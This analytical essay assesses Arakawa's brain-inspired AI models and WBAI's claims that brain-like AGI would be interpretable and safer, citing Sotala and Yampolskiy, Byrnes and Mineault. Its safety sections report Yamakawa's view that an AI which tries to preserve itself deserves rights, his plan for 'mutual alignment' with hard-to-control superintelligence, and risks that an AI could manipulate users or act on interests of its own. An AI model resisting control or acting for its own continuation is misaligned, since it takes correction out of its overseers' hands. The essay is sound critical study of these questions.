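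A second small network predicts each word from the previous word and the scene. Arakawa hand-coded most of the information it receives about the scene. The network is given shapes and colours already identified, and his code calculates each figure's direction, whether it has just turned, and whether a wall or another figure is near. For a nearby figure, the code also calculates whether it is approaching, whether it is moving the same way and whether a collision is coming. It does this for every figure on the screen, whether or not the agent is looking at it. In 2015 Arakawa had wanted the learner to form its own concepts of movement, but here his code supplies most of what makes up the verbs' meanings.

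The agent first learned statistical features of the 20 words from 53,982 sentences, and then which words went with which shapes and colours. It trained for 2,000 episodes of 100 time steps, each with two figures. Arakawa then had it produce 2,642 sentences. The subject was the name of a shape in 87% of them, and when a colour followed, it was the figure's actual colour 84% of the time. For sentences whose subject matched a figure on the screen, he measured recall (the share of what the agent should have expressed that it got right) and precision (the share of what it expressed that was true).

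| Part of the sentence | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | 63% | 70% |
| Direction | 82% | 82% |
| "Moving with" another figure | 61% | 85% |
| Object | 75% | 100% |

The experiment was mainly meant to confirm that shifting the gaze works, and Arakawa takes the object score as that confirmation. The agent omitted or missed a quarter of the objects but named the rest correctly. However, the test was easy, because an agent that looks away from the first of two figures on the screen has only one other figure to look at, and the environment supplies that figure's shape.

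Arakawa himself says the agent did badly on verbs. Its score of 63% is a modest gain over the roughly 48% he calculates for random guessing in proportion to each verb's frequency, and the gain may be smaller than it looks. Such guessing is right with a probability equal to the sum of the squared frequencies. Arakawa reports that *va* ("goes") makes up about a third of the verbs, so another verb would have to make up around 60% for the sum to reach 48%. A program that always chose that verb would do nearly as well as the trained agent.

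The agent also never described a collision between two figures. Such collisions were rare in training, and Arakawa thinks a memory for single episodes, which the model lacks, might help. The model predicts words from statistics without building phrases, so it doesn't use the parser. Arakawa has working parts of a language learner, but he has not yet combined grammar and grounding in one model.

### Can AI that learns from examples handle rules?

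Arakawa prefers to build architecture first partly because he has a low opinion of what learning from data can achieve. In a paper for a Japanese AGI workshop in November 2022, he argued that mainstream AI is "case-based" and cannot, in principle, solve problems beyond its examples and generalizations of them. Language and mathematics use generative rules, which produce infinitely many sentences or sums from a finite set of elements. No finite set of examples covers an infinite set, so he concluded that case-based AI could not handle either subject, or even addition. He recommended giving it the rule-handling of older symbolic AI.

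The fact that a finite set of examples cannot cover every case does not by itself show that a neural network cannot handle every case. A child learns to add from a finite number of sums because the examples lead to a procedure that works on new ones. Arakawa assumes that infants have an innate ability to handle generative rules, which would explain the child's success. But only experiments can show whether a neural network can learn such a procedure from examples.

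By 2026 the experiments had contradicted Arakawa on mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) records that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which states that every network that stays connected when any single link is removed has a collection of loops that uses each link exactly twice. OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). OpenAI says Astra also formalized and verified a stronger internal model's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. When AGI Society wrote about the proof in September 2026, it was still subject to independent scrutiny. Formalizing a proof means writing it in a language with exact rules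 that a computer can check, which makes it an especially pure exercise in generative rules.

Arakawa's claim about fluid intelligence is harder to test. In May 2025, he told the neurologists that deep learning could not by itself produce the general intelligence associated with the prefrontal cortex, because "by definition" its performance is crystallized. He described a "pure" deep learning system as a collection of rather passive prediction models.

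The ARC Prize Foundation built *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) to measure how efficiently a system adapts to new tasks. It belongs to the family of tests that Arakawa had recommended for his own model. An agent enters an unfamiliar game with no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard set-up, in which a model carries forward only the notes it selects. Its best score was 99.9% with a set-up that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. With the second set-up, at its highest reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It wrote down the rules of each game in its own shorthand and used them to plan.

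Other companies' models soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026 include 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 100%. It also scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, whose static puzzles are closer to what Arakawa had in mind in 2024. ARC Prize does not call these results AGI, and points out that the games have fixed mechanics and closed goals. But by Arakawa's own definition, current AI has a lot of fluid intelligence.

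Arakawa's best defence is that he never denied this of systems like Astra. His "basically" left room for systems that add reinforcement learning and search, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits reinforcement learning as well as pretraining for the model's abilities. The two ARC set-ups also offer him some support. At the same reasoning effort, Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 98.6% when it could keep its earlier reasoning, and OpenAI had already tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score with the same kind of change. The network had the same learned skills in both set-ups and differed only in how much of the current game it retained. This fits Arakawa's belief that fluid intelligence depends on working memory.

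There is some evidence for search too. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program that uses no neural network and searches for short programs that explain each puzzle. It solved 13.33% of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, for a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. Combined with a neural solver, it scored 31.53% on a contest leaderboard. Search without learning shows some fluid intelligence, as Arakawa said of the older AI, but far less than the best trained systems.

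This defence leaves the claim nearly empty, because no test score could count against it if deep learning is crystallized intelligence by definition and any system that copes with new problems must have had something added. The additions that worked also draw little on the brain's layout. OpenAI retained a model's reasoning and condensed its history, without copying a hippocampus or basal ganglia. Reinforcement learning also trains the network itself, so a model can learn to try things, check the result and try again. Arakawa calls trying the essence of fluid intelligence, and judging by these systems, trying can be a learned skill.

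His claim about data is better supported. In the same talk, he said that current AI is not human-like because it needs far more data and computation than a child does. Astra uses few actions, but only after an enormous amount of training, so it isn't a counterexample. Arakawa hasn't built a model that learns from as little data as a child either. His grounded model used about 2,700 sentences for every word in its vocabulary before its main training began.

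## Would an AI modelled on the brain be safer?

Arakawa has said little in public about AI safety. His fullest statement came in an October 2019 talk, where he argued that copying the brain could help make AI agents "socially beneficial". Yamakawa has written far more on the subject and goes further than Arakawa. He thinks a human-like AGI could help people live alongside superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Both expect people to understand a machine better if it is designed like the human brain.

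### Arakawa's case in 2019

Arakawa wanted AI agents that could collaborate with people at work. Such agents need to cope with new situations and communicate, so he proposed making them human-like. He tentatively hoped that a common background would help people and agents understand each other.

Arakawa acknowledged drawbacks on a slide titled "Side-effects of Mimicking Humans", writing that some humans are "bad, really bad" and that humans can also be mentally ill. He thought that simulating humans could help researchers understand the badness and then control it in AI, and that simulating mental disorders might contribute to a cure. He also hoped that simulated humans would make machine learning easier to explain. A trained network's behaviour is usually hard to explain because it depends on many learned numbers that nobody can read directly.

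People can now communicate easily with language models, even though nobody modelled their structure on the cortex. Part of the reason is that the models get a common background with people from text. Arakawa pointed to this in 2025, when he called them human-like in being "a total collection of human writings".

Being easy to talk to also has both benefits and risks for safety. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) raises the possibility that systems designed to model emotion or social cognition could manipulate their users. Arakawa's next planned model would infer what other agents intend. An agent with that ability could use it to help people or mislead them.

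### Does a brain region's name explain a module?

Yamakawa is much more confident than Arakawa that people can explain how such systems work. In the call for the *1st International Whole Brain Architecture Workshop*, Yamakawa (2024) stated flatly that systems with human-like architectures provide "intrinsic high interpretability and human compatibility". He gave his reasoning in a short Japanese essay, *超知能と人類の架け橋としてのヒト脳型AI* ("Human-brain-like AI as a bridge between superintelligence and humanity") (Yamakawa, 2024).

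An observer could interpret the AI's mental life, including pain and empathy, by matching its computations with activity in the human nervous system. The essay's term for this is "brain-based interpretability". For example, if a component represents a circuit that is active when people feel pain, activity in that component would be a sign that the AI might be in pain too.

For this to work, the component has to do what the real circuit does, and neuroscientists have to know what the circuit's activity means. Yamakawa conceded in 2021 that nothing guarantees a component diagram matches the brain's true function. He also expected software to become less like the brain as development went on, so he wanted repeated checks.

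WBAI's practice of keeping rival diagrams causes a further problem. One diagram might label a circuit as predicting another person's distress, while a rival labels it as predicting what the AI would lose by helping. If the circuit becomes active just before the AI refuses to help someone, we can't tell from the labels whether the AI foresaw the distress and refused anyway or was working out what it would lose.

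Arakawa had a simpler version of this difficulty with his playing-card agent. He could not match the internal variables of its shape module to the elements of the images. The module's name described the job he had given it, but not how it did that job.

An inspector can still use a brain label to decide where to look and to predict what should happen if the component fails. The label would deserve more trust if the software passed Yamakawa's proposed comparison with brain-damaged patients. An engineer could disable parts of any modular system, but with a brain-like one, the results could be compared with decades of clinical findings. Software is also easier to study than a living brain, because a researcher can record every variable and repeat the same episode exactly.

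Arakawa's goal of explaining machine learning may not require brain-like AI. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap of ways neuroscience might make AI safer, includes a proposal to use neuroscientists' methods on ordinary black-box systems. Researchers could do that without restructuring the systems to resemble a brain.

### Does understanding a harmful drive give control over it?

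Arakawa's argument about human badness assumes that a simulation would show where that badness comes from, and that engineers could use this knowledge to control it. Others have had a similar hope for whole brain emulation, the one-to-one modelling of a brain. The Foresight Institute's *Advancing Safe AI Neurotech BCI and WBE for AI Alignment* presents emulation as a possible way to understand human nature well enough to align AI, that is, to make it pursue what people want.

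A good simulation would allow experiments that nobody could perform on people. A researcher could put a simulated person through a quarrel, then repeat the same quarrel with one circuit weakened and see whether the person still turned violent. An engineer could then weaken the same circuit in an AI, and undo the change if it caused problems.

But the simulation would have to behave badly for the same reasons people do. Arakawa's models have been rewarded for correct answers, surprising effects and a caretaker's approval. None has anything like a motive to harm, so his own work has not yet tested this part of his case. Anyone who learns how to make an AI less cruel has probably also learned how to make it more cruel, so the knowledge could be misused.

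In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for making AGI safe, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) point out that humans have a long record of abusing power, and that relatively small brain injuries can greatly change a person's behaviour. They still find it plausible that engineers could design a human-like AGI without these faults.

They worry that the design might not stay safe when someone modifies it. One of their examples is LIDA, a cognitive architecture in which many small processes compete for the system's attention. Some of these processes could detect morally relevant facts and form alliances to bring those facts to attention. Good behaviour would then depend on the right alliance winning every time. An engineer who understood each process might still not know which alliance would win, and it might be impossible to ensure that the right one would keep winning after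 a drastic change to the system.

Mineault and colleagues would avoid copying human faults by copying particular abilities, such as robust perception, cooperation and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others think). They expect a naive replica of the brain's architecture to reproduce human weaknesses, including bias and a readiness for war, along with human strengths. They add that copying an admirable person such as Gandhi would not solve this problem, because even identical twins can lead very different lives, and a copy with different experiences might not behave like the original.

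Selective copying is a real alternative to WBAI's plan, which covers the whole brain and so would bring in human vices too. However, it requires researchers to know which mechanisms make people safe to be around, and nobody yet knows enough to copy only those. According to an opinion piece in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, many of the most relevant mechanisms are poorly understood, including how people balance competing rewards and how they simulate other minds to cooperate. Mineault and colleagues also admit that it is very hard to forecast which properties of the brain matter for safety.

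### Where would its values come from?

WBAI's wiring data don't describe what a person cares about. A plan of what human brains have in common would fit both kind and cruel people, so it can't explain why an AI built from it would turn out kind or cruel.

Arakawa's model of the cortex and basal ganglia is a small example. It learned to block wrong actions only because they carried a penalty, and Arakawa chose that penalty himself rather than basing it on anatomy.

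The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* centres on this issue. It concerns AGI that would learn and think on principles similar to the brain's. Byrnes sees the brain as combining large learning algorithms, for instance in the cortex, with specific evolved reflexes in the hypothalamus and brainstem. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, which announced a substantial revision, he argues that a brain-like AGI will have an explicit reward function, a rule that scores what happens to it, and that whether the AGI is aligned with people will depend critically on this rule. He considers the problem unsolved, so he doesn't treat resemblance to the brain as enough to make an AGI safe.

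In the Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* (2025), Byrnes distinguishes two approaches. The builders of a "controlled AGI" would try to control directly what it wants. The builders of a "social-instinct AGI" would work out the innate drives behind human compassion and morality, and give the machine something similar. The second approach is close to what Yamakawa means by human compatibility. A whole-brain map could help with it, because the map includes the hypothalamus and brainstem and could show which circuits could produce a social drive. Researchers would still have to discover what triggers the drive and how strongly it competes with other drives.

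Mineault and colleagues treat that discovery as a separate research problem. They classify each proposal by the part of AI safety it might improve. They put inferring the brain's loss functions, the quantities that its learning reduces, under "specification", which concerns getting an AI to do what people mean. They put better cognitive architectures, meaning larger versions of Bayesian models of the mind, under simulation and "assurance", which is checking that a system works as intended. A wiring-based design such as WBAI's also seems better suited to checking an AI than to giving it good aims.

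Sotala and Yampolskiy are more hopeful, and rank human-like architectures among the most promising long-term approaches, because an AGI that learned as people do intuitively seems most capable of learning human values. People acquire much of their morality through experience, and no one has managed to write all of it down as rules.

But they warn that even a minor departure from the human design could lead an AGI to values that most people would find undesirable. WBAI's design departs from it in more than minor ways. Its wiring draws on several species, its designers may add circuits that anatomists have not described, and its programmers put standard learning algorithms inside the modules. Even a perfect resemblance to humans would leave some risk, since some humans argue that humanity should die out. Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that a sufficiently human-like AGI might be relatively safe,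 but less safe than one that successfully worked out what people would want on reflection.

### A mediator between people and superintelligence

In his 2024 essay, Yamakawa expects that people will find it hard to keep superintelligence under control, and he thinks alignment research is limited by its assumption that AI is a tool. He therefore proposes "mutual alignment", in which people and superintelligent systems recognise each other's sovereignty and dignity and adjust to one another. He also makes a moral case for it, arguing that if an AI tries to preserve itself and reacts to its circumstances with something like pain, ethical consistency requires people to treat it as a new species with rights.

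In this plan, a human-brain-like AGI would help humans and superintelligences trust each other. It would think like a human, but at close to the speed of a superintelligence. A superintelligence with a different design could use it as a simulator to learn how people think, and the brain-like AGI would explain the superintelligence's reasoning to people. It would also preserve human culture, argue among the superintelligences for the welfare of living humans, and be humanity's successor. Yamakawa wants developers to be ready to convert the earliest AGI, whoever builds it, into a brain-like form, so WBAI intends to publish the design as soon as possible.

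People would first have to trust the mediator. It would reason too fast for them to follow, so their trust would depend on brain-based interpretability. The mediator might also have to be more than human to understand a superintelligence, and each improvement could make it less like the people it spoke for. Its roles as mediator and successor might conflict, because a successor has its own interests and may not be the best advocate for those it succeeds.

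A superintelligence would also need a reason to negotiate. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that returning favours and punishing betrayal is a good strategy only when the parties have similar power. They also cite psychological research in which people who felt powerful devalued the less powerful and felt less compassion for those who suffered. A mediator with human psychology might treat ordinary humans the same way once it had the speed and standing that Yamakawa wants for it.

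His plan does partly answer another of their objections, that human-like AGIs would lose out to designs that are easier to modify and improve. Yamakawa's mediator doesn't have to be the most capable system, as long as it exists and the stronger systems have some use for it.

Converting a finished AI of another kind into a brain-like one is a bigger practical obstacle. WBAI's method is for building software from a brain design, and the essay gives no procedure for conversion. WBAI also has no working whole-brain software to serve as the target. If an early AGI arrived soon, its developers would receive hypotheses about the brain, and they would need a reason to interrupt their work to use them.

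Publishing the design could also do harm. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that partial emulations would give AI developers dangerous capabilities before a complete emulation could make anyone safer. WBAI is not attempting emulation, but its approach would also produce useful parts before a complete system, and WBAI originally promised to speed up AGI. Mineault and colleagues prefer research that improves safety without drastically increasing capability, and research that fulfilled WBAI's promise would not meet that standard. So far the danger seems small, because the leading AI systems have advanced without WBAI's designs.

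Since 2025 Yamakawa has argued for coexistence with AI of any design. In a June 2025 manifesto, he wrote that humanity's most promising route to a sustainable future is symbiosis with AIs, in which each protects the other's well-being. He is a director of the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), which is separate from WBAI. ALIGN's *Greetings on the Establishment of "Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter"* (2026) announced a group, chaired by Yamakawa, to pursue this aim from January 2026.

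The manifesto doesn't depend on brain-like AI, but Yamakawa has continued to argue separately for modelling AI on the brain. In March 2026, he and Tawatsuji published "The Enduring Value of Human Brain-morphic AGI in the Era of Universal Intelligence" in the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's *Artificial Intelligence* (Vol. 41, No. 2).

### Arakawa's warning in 2025

In his May 2025 talk to neurologists, Arakawa warned that "human-like AI is dangerous (as humans are)!" He had already questioned whether AGI needs neuroscience, and he went on to claim that human-like AI can still help people understand humans.

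Most of this was already in the 2019 talk, which listed human badness as a side effect and models of mental disorder as a benefit. The 2025 slides leave out the step from understanding badness to controlling it in AI. The omission is only weak evidence that Arakawa had lost confidence in that step, because he was speaking briefly to an audience with more reason to care about illness than about controlling machines.

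"As humans are" may even understate the danger. A dangerous person has one body and a limited working day, and usually needs other people's help to do great harm. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that an AGI could be easy to copy, and the whole brain architecture approach aims at abilities "similar to or beyond those of humans". Mineault and colleagues see an advantage in human-like intelligence because people have experience of dealing with it, but that experience is with other people, whose powers are roughly equal to their own.

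On the slide after the warning, Arakawa asked the neurologists to contribute brain-like models of intelligence based on WBAI's database, which he said WBAI was compiling to build human-like AI. This request is easier to reconcile with the warning if the models are small. In the talk he mentioned the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a patient has to discover an unstated rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. Patients with frontal-lobe damage often keep using the old rule. A researcher could disable part of a model that performs this task and see whether it made the same mistake, and a model that only sorts cards would pose little danger.
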